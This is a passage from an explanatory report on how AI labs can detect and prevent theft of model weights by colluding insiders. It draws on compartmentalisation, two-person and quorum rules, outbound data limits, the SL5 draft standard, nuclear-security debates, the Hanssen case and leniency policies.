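TellTail, the algorithm that did best on one version of the 2021 data, compares the number of links inside a group with the number expected by chance, as lift does. Jecmen and colleagues suggest adding other information, such as past co-authorship and how well a paper matches the reviewer's field, to separate shared interests from favours. The equivalent at a lab would be accurate records of who is assigned to what. The researchers assumed that all of the original bids were honest, though, and real colluders may not behave like randomly chosen people with extra bids. Still, the study's result is a warning for labs, because a ring of ten would be very large compared with those in known insider thefts.

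Direct tests on colluding insiders are hard to find. None of these four studies concerns employees who steal from their employer, and Kausar and colleagues leave collusive insiders to future work. Graph methods have done well on logs like CERT's, but those logs are simulated, and a detector can score well by finding malicious individuals without connecting any accomplices. To get better evidence, a lab could repeat Google's trial with volunteers, ask some to work in pairs, and compare how often its analysts found one member of a pair, both members, and the link between them.

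### Teamwork, and accomplices with no shared record

Honest teamwork can look like collusion even after careful adjustment. When a training run crashes at night, six engineers may open the same checkpoint, approve each other's changes and enter the same room within an hour, although they do none of this in a normal week. An incident report can explain this activity. Other honest links have no paperwork, such as when an experienced engineer informally helps a new one or two friends prefer to review each other's code.

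Some accomplices leave too few records for statistical methods to detect them. Forty approvals form a pattern, but if a theft needs Ben's help only once, his approval is one among 10,000. No measure of association can distinguish it from the others, so the lab would have to notice something wrong with the transfer itself.

Others have no connection inside the company. Records of who met whom at Los Alamos could not have linked Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall as conspirators, since neither knew that the other was a spy. Of the 299 malicious insiders with a known partner in cases collected by Carnegie Mellon University, 171 had partners only outside the organisation, so their employers' logs held no second employee to find. Even when two insiders cooperate, they may work for different companies, as Samaneh Ghandali and her husband allegedly did, so neither employer's records cover both.

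## How far do compartments and two-person rules stop a group?

Because log searches can miss accomplices, a lab also needs to arrange its work so that nobody can complete a theft alone. A large enough group can still combine its members' access, so these rules make collusion harder but do not rule it out. A physical limit on outgoing data does not depend on employees' honesty in the same way, but it protects only large files.

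### Compartments, from governments to labs

Under an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, people may read a classified US government document only if they have a security clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and have a "need-to-know", which means that an official task requires the information. For the most sensitive intelligence, agencies also keep a list of the people they have admitted to each compartment. Someone who is not on the list cannot read the material, whatever their clearance.

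The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advises governments on protecting nuclear material, recommends in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) that nuclear sites divide areas, duties, time and information so that one insider is unlikely to have enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a theft. An AI lab can apply each part of this advice.

| Division | At a nuclear site | A possible equivalent at a lab |
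|---|---|---|
| Areas | Staff enter only the areas their work requires | Technicians who service the cooling cannot open the racks that hold weights |
| Duties | Nobody has all the permissions that a theft needs | The engineer who writes code for the weight servers cannot approve it |
| Time | Access to a critical area ends with the shift | Permission to debug a model expires when the repair is finished |
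| Information | The site stores sensitive information in separately controlled pieces | Each team can read only its own part of a training recipe |

A lab would probably start by separating projects, so that staff working on one model cannot open another model's files. Separating code is harder, because engineers often need to read what their colleagues have written. One option is to let the team that cleans training data run the training software without reading its source code. The strictest compartment is a weight enclave, an isolated part of a data centre that holds the only usable copies of the weights and limits what can leave. Researchers outside the enclave can only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

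### How many people a theft needs

Compartments help against a group because they raise the number of people it needs. Suppose a theft requires permission to read the weights, approve a transfer, and close the alert that the transfer sets off. If Anna, Ben and Carla each have one of these permissions, all three must take part. But if Ben also covers the alert desk at weekends, he and Anna can carry out the theft then without Carla.

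How well compartments and two-person rules work depends on the size of the smallest group whose combined permissions cover every step of a theft. One badly designed role can reduce that size for the whole lab. It also tends to fall over time, because people who change projects often keep their old access. The IAEA therefore wants nuclear sites to review access rules whenever a process or the layout of an area changes.

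The IAEA says that planning for collusion is difficult because there are so many combinations of insiders. It suggests evaluating the measures that help prevent collusion, such as compartments and surveillance, instead of imagining every possible group. A lab may be able to check the possible groups directly, since most of its permissions are already recorded in software. A staff of 4,000 can form 10.7 billion groups of three, but if they have only 50 different sets of permissions, there are 22,100 combinations to check, including those in which people have the same set. A computer can check these quickly, but it would miss informal access, such as a password that two colleagues share.

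Each additional partner also gives the lab another chance of a warning. Suppose a colleague whom a thief approaches agrees 20 percent of the time, reports the approach 40 percent of the time, and otherwise refuses but keeps quiet. If the thief keeps asking until someone either agrees or reports it, then

P(finding a partner before anyone reports it) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3

With these invented figures, a thief who needs two partners succeeds one time in nine, and a thief who needs three succeeds one time in 27. The odds would be better for a thief who asks only close friends or relatives, as members of many known spy rings did. Compartments make this harder too, because a willing friend may not have the permission the theft requires.

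### A shorter list of suspects

Compartments also narrow the list of suspects after a theft. If 1,000 employees can read a training recipe that turns up at a competitor, the lab has 1,000 possible thieves and 499,500 possible pairs. Limiting access to 15 employees reduces this to 15 possible thieves and 105 pairs. The IAEA advises sites to record who opened sensitive information and when, to protect those records from alteration, and to use access records to draw up a first list of suspects.

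Sometimes the stolen material suggests that more than one person was involved. Suppose a lab divides a recipe between two compartments of 15 and 12 people, with nobody in both. If both halves leak, either someone got past the access controls or at least one person in each compartment was a source. Taking one person from each compartment gives 15 × 12 = 180 possible pairs. The two sources may be unaware of each other, as Fuchs and Hall were at Los Alamos.

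Such a list can leave out the thief. An administrator may be able to read files without appearing on the access list, and a colleague may have overheard a conversation. Records can also be wrong about who was present. Google's showed Linwei Ding entering a building when an intern had used his card. Most people on a list may also be innocent, as 14 of 15 would be if only one were guilty.

### What compartments cost

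Researchers who cannot see each other's work may repeat another team's experiments. They also have to wait for permissions, and some useful collaborations never start because neither team knows what the other is doing.

A more serious objection to compartments is that shared knowledge exposes errors. The physicist Richard Feynman described a wartime example at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the atomic bomb. Workers there did not know that storing too much of the uranium together could start a chain reaction. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed the danger, and the army then had to let Feynman explain the physics to the plant's staff. At an AI lab, someone outside a project might notice a fault in its training data or a test that gives misleading results, but only if they can see the work.

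Compartments can weaken other security measures. Colleagues can notice misuse of a system only if they know what normal use looks like, and compartments can keep them from learning that. A two-person rule also needs at least two people who understand the same task, so it won't work if each person is the only expert on their part.

A lab can reduce these drawbacks by sharing results and safety findings widely while restricting weights and the details needed to reproduce a training run. It can also let a few reviewers see several compartments. Those reviewers would help catch mistakes, but they would be especially valuable to someone recruiting accomplices, because one of them could replace several ordinary employees.

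### Who chooses the second person

Nuclear sites use the two-person rule as a form of surveillance. Under the IAEA's guidance, both people must have a clear view of each other and of the nuclear material. Each must have enough training to recognise an unauthorised action and be able to report it in time for someone to stop it. For a transfer of model weights, a clear view would mean that the approver can check which files will move, their sizes and their destination, not just read the requester's description.

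Whether such a rule stops a group depends heavily on who picks the approver. Suppose 20 custodians can authorise transfers of weights and three of them are working together. One of the three makes a request, which leaves two accomplices among the other 19 custodians. If the system picks one approver at random, then

P(approver is an accomplice) = 2/19 = 10.5%

If it picks two,

P(both approvers are accomplices) = 2/19 × 1/18 = 0.6%

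The protection disappears if the requester chooses, because the requester can simply pick the accomplices.

| Approvals needed from other custodians | Chance that all come from accomplices, with a random draw | The same chance if the requester chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

Requiring three other approvals stops this group in either case, since it has only two members besides the requester. But every legitimate transfer would then take four people's time.

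The percentages apply to a single request. If a requester could withdraw a request and resubmit it to a newly drawn approver, the chance of drawing an accomplice at least once in six attempts would be 1 − (17/19)⁶, or 49 percent. A lab can prevent this by keeping the same approver for a repeated request and having security staff review withdrawn requests.

The table also assumes that honest approvers never make mistakes. If they approve one bad request in five because they are busy or trust the requester, the chance that a theft gets past one random approver rises from 10.5 to 28 percent:

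2/19 + 17/19 × 1/5 = 28%

With two random approvers, the risk is about 8 percent if their mistakes are independent. In this example, carelessness contributes more to the risk than collusion, so training approvers and giving them enough time may help more than adding another approver.

### Why two people are not independent

If each custodian independently has a 1 percent chance of being corruptible, the chance that both members of a given pair are corruptible is 1 in 10,000. Recruitment raises the risk, as it did for Anna and Ben. If a corrupt custodian has a one in five chance of winning over a friend and can use that friend as the approver, the risk is 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 in 500.

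Assigning approvers at random removes most of that advantage. If the thief has recruited one friend among 19 possible approvers, the system picks that friend one time in 19. This lowers the risk for a single request to 1 in 9,500, close to the figure for two independent people.

The IAEA warns that the two-person rule stops working if the two people become complacent, for example through long friendship, and advises managers to change the members of each team whenever possible. Rotation helps, but less than random assignment if staff know the rota weeks ahead. It also helps less in a small group where everyone has worked together for years.

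### Quorums and divided keys

Under quorum approval (any k of n people), a lab might require three of five custodians to unlock a stored copy of the weights. A theft then needs three dishonest custodians, and the lab can still open the copy if two are ill or have left. Requiring all five would make theft harder, but one missing custodian could lock everyone out.

Software can enforce a quorum by counting approvals, but someone who controls the software may be able to change the count. Secret sharing avoids this by dividing the encryption key itself. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and its simplest version uses a straight line.

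Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two custodians should be able to recover it. The lab picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

y = 7 + 3x

To let any two of three custodians recover a key, here the number 7, a lab can choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and give each custodian one point on it: (1, 10) to Anna, (2, 13) to Ben and (3, 16) to Carla. Anna and Ben can draw the only line through their two points and see where it crosses the axis. Anna alone learns nothing useful, because lines through her point can cross the axis anywhere. For a quorum of three, the lab uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and for a quorum of k, a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime, so that fewer than k points leave every possible key equally likely.

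Secret sharing protects a key only while it stays divided. When three custodians combine their shares on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the whole key. A lab can combine the shares inside tamper-resistant hardware or use threshold cryptography. In threshold cryptography, each custodian's device does part of the calculation, and nobody assembles the key. When a custodian leaves, the lab should issue new shares and destroy the old ones. If the former custodian may have helped to copy the key, the lab also has to re-encrypt the files with a new key.

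Divided keys are most useful for stored copies and backups. A model has to be decrypted to run, and the lab then depends on the security of the machine running it.

### People who can override the rule

A theft that should need three people may need only one if that person controls the approval system. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who rarely enters a nuclear site but can issue a false order for delivery to an outside location. People in several roles at a lab could have similar power.

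| Role | Why the rule may not hold | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the approval software | Can change how many approvals a transfer needs | Require a second approval for changes to the settings, and store the logs where the administrator cannot edit them |
| Administrator of accounts or badges | Can issue credentials that let one person appear as two | Have another team check new credentials |
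| Engineer with emergency access | Can act before anyone approves | Alert a separate team at once and review every use |
| Senior manager | Can put pressure on a subordinate to approve | Choose approvers who do not report to the requester |
| Security analyst | Can close an alert about a transfer | Give a random sample of closed alerts to a different analyst |

Emergency access is the hardest of these to remove, because a lab may need to shut down or repair a system when only one qualified person is available. But it can be narrower than normal access. For example, an engineer who can stop a server without a second approval does not need permission to copy its data.

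Physical separation also protects less against an insider with privileged computer access. The IAEA notes that such an insider might be able to compromise physically separate equipment remotely and at the same time. Since physical barriers may not delay the insider, it concludes that security for computer systems should rely mainly on prevention, detection and response. It also recommends checking network administrators more often and more thoroughly than staff in less sensitive jobs.

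Security staff can be insiders too. The IAEA says response procedures should allow for the possibility that someone involved in the response is an adversary, who could, for example, report a fake emergency to distract the others. A lab should therefore send its approval records to more than one team.

### Limits that do not depend on trust

Rather than decide whether to trust a requester, a lab can limit how fast any data leaves the place where it keeps the weights. If the connection can carry only one megabit per second, one terabyte takes

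8,000,000,000,000 bits / 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

This limit, unlike a monthly quota for each person, stays the same whether one employee or ten send the data, because they all share the connection.

Slowing a theft also gives the lab more time to notice it. Suppose monitoring has a 2 percent chance of detecting the transfer each day. Over 93 days, the chance of detecting it is 1 − 0.98⁹³, or about 85 percent. The real figure would be lower if the monitoring kept missing the transfer for the same reason each day.

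A compressed or partial copy would take less time. RAND advised teams to assume a copy a tenth of the full size, which would cut the 93 days to about nine and the chance of detection to 17 percent. The lab should base the limit on this smaller size and count all of its copies together. If three enclaves each held the same terabyte and each had its own one-megabit connection, people with access to all three could take a different third from each and finish in 31 days.

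The limit also restricts honest work. One megabit per second is enough to send about 20,000 words of plain text each second, so it would not slow down a modest number of people reading a model's answers. But ten gigabytes of measurements from inside a model would take 22 hours to transfer out, so the lab would have to analyse such data inside the enclave and send out only the results.

Several kinds of theft remain possible despite the limit. A training recipe may fit in a few pages, which would cross the connection in well under a second. Someone could use a model's answers to train an imitation of it without taking the weights. Employees could also carry a storage device out or tamper with the equipment that enforces the limit, so the lab still needs searches and two-person rules around the hardware.

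### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed public plan for combining these measures is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. The draft is dated March 2026 and appeared online as a paper in May. It sets out requirements for SL5, RAND's highest security level, and concentrates on those that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

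The design places weight enclaves inside a larger protected area, the SL5 Network. The network has no connection to outside networks and supports the lab's most sensitive research. The enclaves are for training, fine-tuning and any other work that needs direct access to the weights. Each enclave must be in a single building. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other, and transfers too large for the outbound limit have to travel on encrypted storage devices.

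Hardware enforces the outbound limit, so the limit still works if monitoring fails. Thiergart and colleagues do not give a speed and list the right threshold as an open question, because it depends on the threat and the size of the model. They say the limit assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs researchers need. If this stops being true, a lab needs other controls.

Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. A signature is a mark that nobody can produce without a secret key, and the AI chips check it before running the code. Researchers often write and run code interactively when exploring a problem, but they may not do so in an enclave. They can experiment more freely in the rest of the SL5 Network, where machines have no direct access to the weights.

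The chips are also meant to decrypt weights only inside the chip and to refuse unsigned code, even if someone had full control of the host computer. This would take away much of an administrator's power to override the rules. But the chips run on built-in software called firmware, and under the draft they accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so the lab would have to trust the manufacturer's staff.

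Current chips do not meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor for memory isolation and code checks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. The draft describes two possible defenses, checking the order of operations or allowing only larger blocks of code that the lab has verified as a whole, but it does not determine whether either is feasible.

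The draft requires two-person control in both software and buildings. Important operations on weights or their keys need two authorised people, at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in a "Red Zone", a hardened area that contains equipment on the SL5 Network. Anyone outside the most thoroughly vetted group needs an escort there.

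Thiergart and colleagues say that requiring two approvals reduces the risk from a single actor, which is a weaker claim than saying it stops collusion. The draft includes advice from the US standards agency NIST to consider rotating approvers, but it does not require choosing them at random. A group that included a programmer, a tester and someone able to sign code might still get harmful software into an enclave. The outbound limit would then slow the theft, unless the group could also alter the hardware or misuse the transfers on storage devices.

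The design would hinder research. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites normally have to exchange far more data than the outbound limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying updates between sites on storage devices once a day, but call this speculative. The draft lists requirements and does not report on a working system, so it provides no evidence of how well the measures perform together.

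### Can adding guards reduce security?

Requiring more than two people may not make a lab safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites, but the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Leaders have good reasons to add staff after a disaster, since it shows the public that they are acting, but Sagan points out that the right response is unclear when the causes are uncertain.

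Sagan described three ways extra guards could make a site less safe. The first is a common-mode error, where a single fault defeats several protections at once. Any new guard might be an insider, who could help attackers get past all the other guards. The second is social shirking, where people do less because they expect others to do the work. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take more risks.

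All three could happen at a lab. If each custodian has an independent 1 percent chance of being corruptible, a pool of 20 has a 1.7 percent chance of containing at least two corruptible people, and a pool of 40 has a 6.1 percent chance. Pool size matters most when the requester can choose the approver, because with a random draw the chance that a given approver is corruptible stays at 1 percent however large the pool. A lab might overcompensate by giving more people access to weights because a two-person rule makes this seem safe.

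Adding a second approver can weaken security if both approvers shirk. Suppose one approver catches 80 percent of bad requests. Two equally careful approvers, working independently, would catch 96 percent. But if each relies on the other and catches only half, together they catch 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent, which is less than one careful approver would catch. The second approver improves security only if each still catches more than about 55 percent.

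Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's work, but argued that this does not settle whether a site should have more guards. He objected to Sagan's model of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a fraction of what remains. The table shows what these assumptions imply if guards fail independently and security fails only when all of them fail.

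| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each extra guard takes off 15% of what remains | Each extra guard takes off 5% of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The assumption changes the answer completely for a large force. But a second guard helps in all three columns, so even Sagan's model is compatible with a two-person rule. The model is a reason not to assume that a third, fourth or fifth approval adds as much as the second.

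Bunn also pointed out that a larger guard force can make insiders easier to handle. A very small team may not have enough people for a two-person rule, while a larger one can keep at least two people at every point where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. He noted that the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons use a three-person rule. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among 20 would probably make little difference. This argument applies less well to information theft, because the traitor does not have to win a fight and may need to copy the files only once.

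He added his own reasons to worry about rapid expansion. Existing guards may have to work longer hours, and a site that hires in a hurry may cut training or background checks. Interviews with guards at US nuclear plants suggested that some of this happened after 2001. A lab that suddenly needed 40 custodians instead of 20 might make similar compromises.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. Common-mode errors and shirking could make extra guards counterproductive, as Sagan feared, but overcompensation alone did not. This shows that the effect is possible in principle, but it is weak evidence of how strong the two mechanisms are at a real site, because the simulation started from Sagan's own hypotheses.

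Bunn had already noted that there was no public data on the strength of these effects. At a Stanford discussion recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders. They went on to study real cases together. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which they wrote for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, includes the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards. Both were Sikhs, and she had sent the army into the Sikhs' holiest shrine a few months earlier. Both guards had turned against her over this shared grievance, so neither acted as a check on the other.

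Bunn proposed filling the gap for nuclear sites with data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. A lab could test its approvers more cheaply. Security staff could submit harmless requests that a careful approver should refuse, send some to one person and others to two, and count how many of each get through. If two approvers together catch no more than one does alone, the lab should fix how they check requests before adding a third.

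## How does a lab investigate one suspect when others may be involved?

A software alert, a suspicious request or a worried colleague may lead a lab to suspect one employee. Its investigators then have to find out whether that person is stealing and whether anyone is helping, preferably before the suspect or any accomplice learns of the inquiry. They also have to consider that an investigator may be an accomplice.

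### Who investigates

The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) set requirements for insider threat programmes at US federal agencies that handle classified information, and the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how to meet each of the 26 standards. Contractors with access to such information need these programmes too, and other companies can use the standards as a model.

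Each agency appoints a senior official with direct access to its head and enough rank to obtain records from other departments. A central team, or hub, combines counterintelligence reports, security files, computer-security logs, personnel records and information from law enforcement. It also monitors activity on classified networks with software that can capture keystrokes, screens, messages and copies of files. Lawyers and privacy officials advise the programme. A small agency can meet the standard for combining records without special software if each department brings its paper files to a meeting.

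Records from one department are seldom enough to investigate a suspect. Google, for example, could not have learned from its network logs or badge entries that Linwei Ding was running a company in China.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* recommends a similar mix of departments but only a small core team, because each extra person who knows about an inquiry might disclose it. Each department has a trusted contact who passes a background check, signs a confidentiality agreement and supplies data for the core team to analyse. The university's researchers found that insider-risk programmes worked best when they reported directly to the organisation's leader. Programmes under human resources tended to focus on managing people, while those under IT tended to focus on tools and data.

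### From an alert to an inquiry

If an analyst finds no ordinary explanation for an alert and the matter is serious enough, the team opens a preliminary inquiry. The federal standards require written procedures for what investigators must record and which steps need approval. Most agencies also set deadlines so that no one remains under suspicion indefinitely.

A lab should preserve evidence before it questions anyone. Investigators copy the logs, messages and contents of work devices, leave the originals unaltered and note who handles each copy. If there may be accomplices, investigators should also save the records of the suspect's close colleagues and of everyone who used the missing files, since many systems delete old logs automatically. The *Common Sense Guide* suggests concentrating on the 30 days before and after an employee with access to trade secrets resigns. A search limited to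 that period would have missed Ding's main uploads, which ended months before he left.

Investigators can also reveal an investigation through the data they request. If they need one accountant's login times, the *Common Sense Guide* advises asking for the logs of the whole accounting department and another team, then picking out the relevant entries. Regular random audits make such requests look routine. Investigators also need to encrypt their email, because an administrator who can read it may be the suspect or the suspect's friend. These precautions matter even more when several employees may be involved, since the person who supplies the logs may be one of them.

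To find accomplices, investigators can search outward from the suspect's contacts. They should also list each step the theft required and everyone who could have performed it. If the suspect had no permission to approve a transfer that went through, either someone else approved it or a control failed. Investigators should question possible participants separately and at about the same time, so that they cannot agree on a story.

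### Stopping the suspect or watching for others

The *Common Sense Guide* describes a research chemist who accepted a job with a competitor. In the four months before he left, he opened more than 15,000 documents and 20,000 abstracts. He downloaded 15 times as much data as the next heaviest user, but his employer noticed only after he resigned. According to the guide, a team that spots such activity earlier can either dismiss the employee and call in law enforcement, or increase monitoring and search older logs to learn how much the employee has taken.

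Dismissing the suspect ends their access to the lab's systems but can warn accomplices, who may destroy evidence, flee or rush to finish the theft. Ali Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him. Continuing to monitor the suspect avoids warning accomplices, but the suspect may complete the theft while investigators watch.

A rough calculation can help with the decision. If an accomplice could do as much harm as Anna, another day of watching her is worthwhile when

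P(Anna has an accomplice) × P(identifying the accomplice that day, if there is one) > P(Anna completes the theft that day)

Suppose investigators think there is a 40 percent chance of an accomplice, whom they would have a 5 percent chance of identifying each day. The left side is then 2 percent, so they should keep watching only if they can hold the daily risk of a completed theft below that. The case for waiting also weakens with time. If 30 days pass and nobody turns up, the chance that Anna has an accomplice falls to

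0.4 × 0.95³⁰ / (0.4 × 0.95³⁰ + 0.6) ≈ 12.5%

and the acceptable risk falls to about 0.6 percent a day. These figures are invented, and the rule assumes that confronting Anna ends any chance of finding the accomplice. If she might confess and name someone, it makes sense to stop her sooner.

A lab may be able to reduce the risk without alerting anyone by lowering the limit on outgoing data for all staff, or by moving the suspect to a project that does not need the weights. If neither is possible and the suspect could copy a whole model in one transfer, the lab should cut off the suspect's access at once, even though an accomplice may escape.

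### Calling in the FBI

With a court's permission, police and federal agents can search homes and obtain bank records and private messages, which a company cannot do. They can also investigate an accomplice who works elsewhere, as Samaneh Ghandali's husband did.

US agencies refer suspected espionage to the FBI under section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 1995. The National Insider Threat Task Force advises them to get to know the relevant FBI office before they have a case, which speeds up the referral and helps keep their evidence admissible in court. Section 811 does not cover private companies, so a lab has to decide for itself when to call the FBI. If it waits too long, the suspect may leave the country. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh.

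Lyons told the Senate that companies have little to gain from reporting a theft. They bear the cost of helping with an investigation that can last years, may lose access to the Chinese market in retaliation, and receive none of the fines. Accounting rules also let them leave the loss out of their financial statements unless it is probable and can be estimated, and few companies can estimate what a secret is worth to a competitor.

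He proposed giving companies that report state-sponsored theft a share of the fines and forfeitures, with a confidential period of 12 to 18 months for the investigation. Confidentiality could help against a ring even without the payment, because accomplices would have less warning.

### When the investigator is the spy

Robert Hanssen spent most of his 25-year FBI career in Soviet counterintelligence, the work of catching Soviet spies. He also spied for Moscow, on and off, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) attributes the years he went undetected more to weak internal security than to his skill.

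Hanssen repeatedly searched the FBI's case system for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. In spring 1999 he came across the FBI's investigation to find a damaging Russian spy. Hanssen was the spy, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen learned within a day. The system could record searches like his, but the FBI reviewed those records only after someone had been accused.

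The FBI had decided early on that the spy worked at the CIA. Although it had information pointing to the FBI, it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees as part of this hunt until late 2000. Despite the doubts of several senior FBI managers, it sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented the CIA officer as a spy and left out important weaknesses in the evidence. The FBI later exonerated him.

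A second spy, working separately, complicated the FBI's search for Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents. In June 1985, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, told the Soviets about two KGB officers who were secretly helping the FBI. Hanssen named the same two men that October. Ames's arrest in 1994 could explain those losses, but the FBI kept looking because it had reports of another spy who had done even more damage. A lab that catches one thief should check whether that person had access to everything that leaked.

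Hanssen had spent years checking whether the FBI suspected him. After new information identified him in late 2000, the FBI kept its suspicion secret and gave him a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily. He started in January 2001. On 12 February agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him, and six days later they arrested him after he left a package at another site.

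The Inspector General's office made 21 recommendations. Several would suit a lab:

- a permanent unit that looks for signs of a spy inside the organisation, even when there is no suspect;
- senior officials from other agencies in the section that hunts spies;
- immediate alerts when someone opens a sensitive case without authorisation, and audits for staff who check whether they are under investigation;
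- written rules for removing possible suspects from an inquiry;
- an assessment of the damage by another body.

The office also objected that the FBI relied on case agents to check who had opened their own files, instead of using a third party. A lab could have an outside law firm or security company review searches of its case records, and keep copies where the lab's security staff cannot delete them. It should also split duties, so that the analyst who investigates an alert cannot close it alone. The *Common Sense Guide* warns that someone working in an insider programme could use it to accuse an innocent person or hide a colleague's theft.

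In some federal programmes, supervisors, colleagues or outside staff review what the analysts do. The National Insider Threat Task Force also advises programmes to keep the details of their monitoring from the IT department, which has the most staff with privileged access. Such reforms can be slow. Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest* reported in 2007 that the FBI had created a recommended unit but had not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behaviour by its own employees.

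### Why colleagues stay silent

The FBI had also missed a tip from Hanssen's family. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, himself an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck told a supervisor, who dismissed his concerns. The two men later remembered the conversation differently, but the Inspector General's office concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify a follow-up. No rule required the supervisor to pass the information on, and the FBI had no central place to collect such reports.

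Many people with a concern never tell a supervisor. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85 percent recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker. Some also thought speaking up would change nothing. The sample was small and the concerns were mostly ordinary workplace problems, but suspicion of a colleague is probably harder to raise, because that person could lose their job.

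The US Defense Department's PERSEREC centre studied how willing people with clearances are to report their colleagues. *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) found that they would report behaviour with an obvious link to espionage but were reluctant to report a colleague's drinking or debts. A lab might therefore get more useful reports by asking employees about specific acts, such as a colleague asking to borrow a badge or asking someone to approve a transfer without checking it.

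An insider programme can also make staff less willing to report problems. If they think it exists to catch them out, they may hide their own mistakes and stop reporting other people's, according to the *Common Sense Guide*. The guide recommends a confidential way to report, and separate protection for whistleblowers. A lab should also promise not to punish anyone who reports an attempt to recruit them, even if they waited a few days before reporting it.

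### Giving accomplices a reason to confess

A thief who wants to confess has more to lose than a colleague with a suspicion. Suppose Anna and Ben have stolen together, and a conviction would do each of them 10 units of harm, counting prison, money and reputation. If both stay silent, the lab has a 20 percent chance of proving its case, so each faces an average harm of 2. If either confesses, both will be convicted, but the court will reduce the harm to the one who confessed to 8. Under a leniency policy, the first to confess loses only a job, a harm of 1, while the second to confess still faces a harm of 8.

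| Anna's choice | Cost to Anna if Ben stays silent | Cost to Anna if Ben confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 | 10 |
| Confess, without leniency | 8 | 8 |
| Confess, with leniency for the first | 1 | 4.5 |

The 4.5 figure assumes that Anna has an even chance of confessing before Ben. Without leniency, she should stay silent if she trusts Ben to do the same, but with leniency each does better to confess, whatever the other does.

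Leniency has less effect if the thieves feel safe. If the lab has only a 5 percent chance of proving its case, the expected penalty is 0.5 when both stay silent, compared with 1 for confessing. Anna then does better by staying silent, but only if she thinks there is less than about an 8 percent chance that Ben will confess. A reward worth 2 would turn her penalty of 1 for confessing into a gain of 1, so she would do better to confess even if she were certain that Ben would stay silent.

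Personal loyalty has the opposite effect. If Ben is Anna's husband and betraying him adds 5 to her losses, confessing while he stays silent gives her a total loss of 6, and silence is again the better choice. Such ties were common in known spy rings, but they don't always keep members silent. Jerry Whitworth offered to expose the Walker ring, though he wanted immunity before giving any names.

The best evidence on leniency comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. In 1993 the US Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, provided it met conditions such as not having led the cartel or forced others to join. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) found that discoveries of cartels increased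 around the time of the change, then fell below their earlier level. This pattern fits the idea that leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, although nobody can count the cartels that remained hidden.

The lesson applies only partly to insider theft. A cartel has to keep coordinating prices, so its members have years to lose trust in each other, while insiders may need to cooperate for only a day. A lab also cannot grant immunity from prosecution. It can agree not to sue, but it should involve prosecutors before it makes any broader promise. It should not offer rewards to the organiser, who could otherwise recruit a colleague and then collect money for reporting the theft.

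### Bounties and false accusations

Lyons proposed offering money or immigration benefits to informants with inside knowledge of state-sponsored theft. The offer would cover members of foreign talent programmes, employees of front companies and others in networks that acquire technology. He modelled this on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants a share of the penalties the agency collects. He also proposed protecting, rather than prosecuting, Chinese researchers who report that their government is pressuring them to cooperate.

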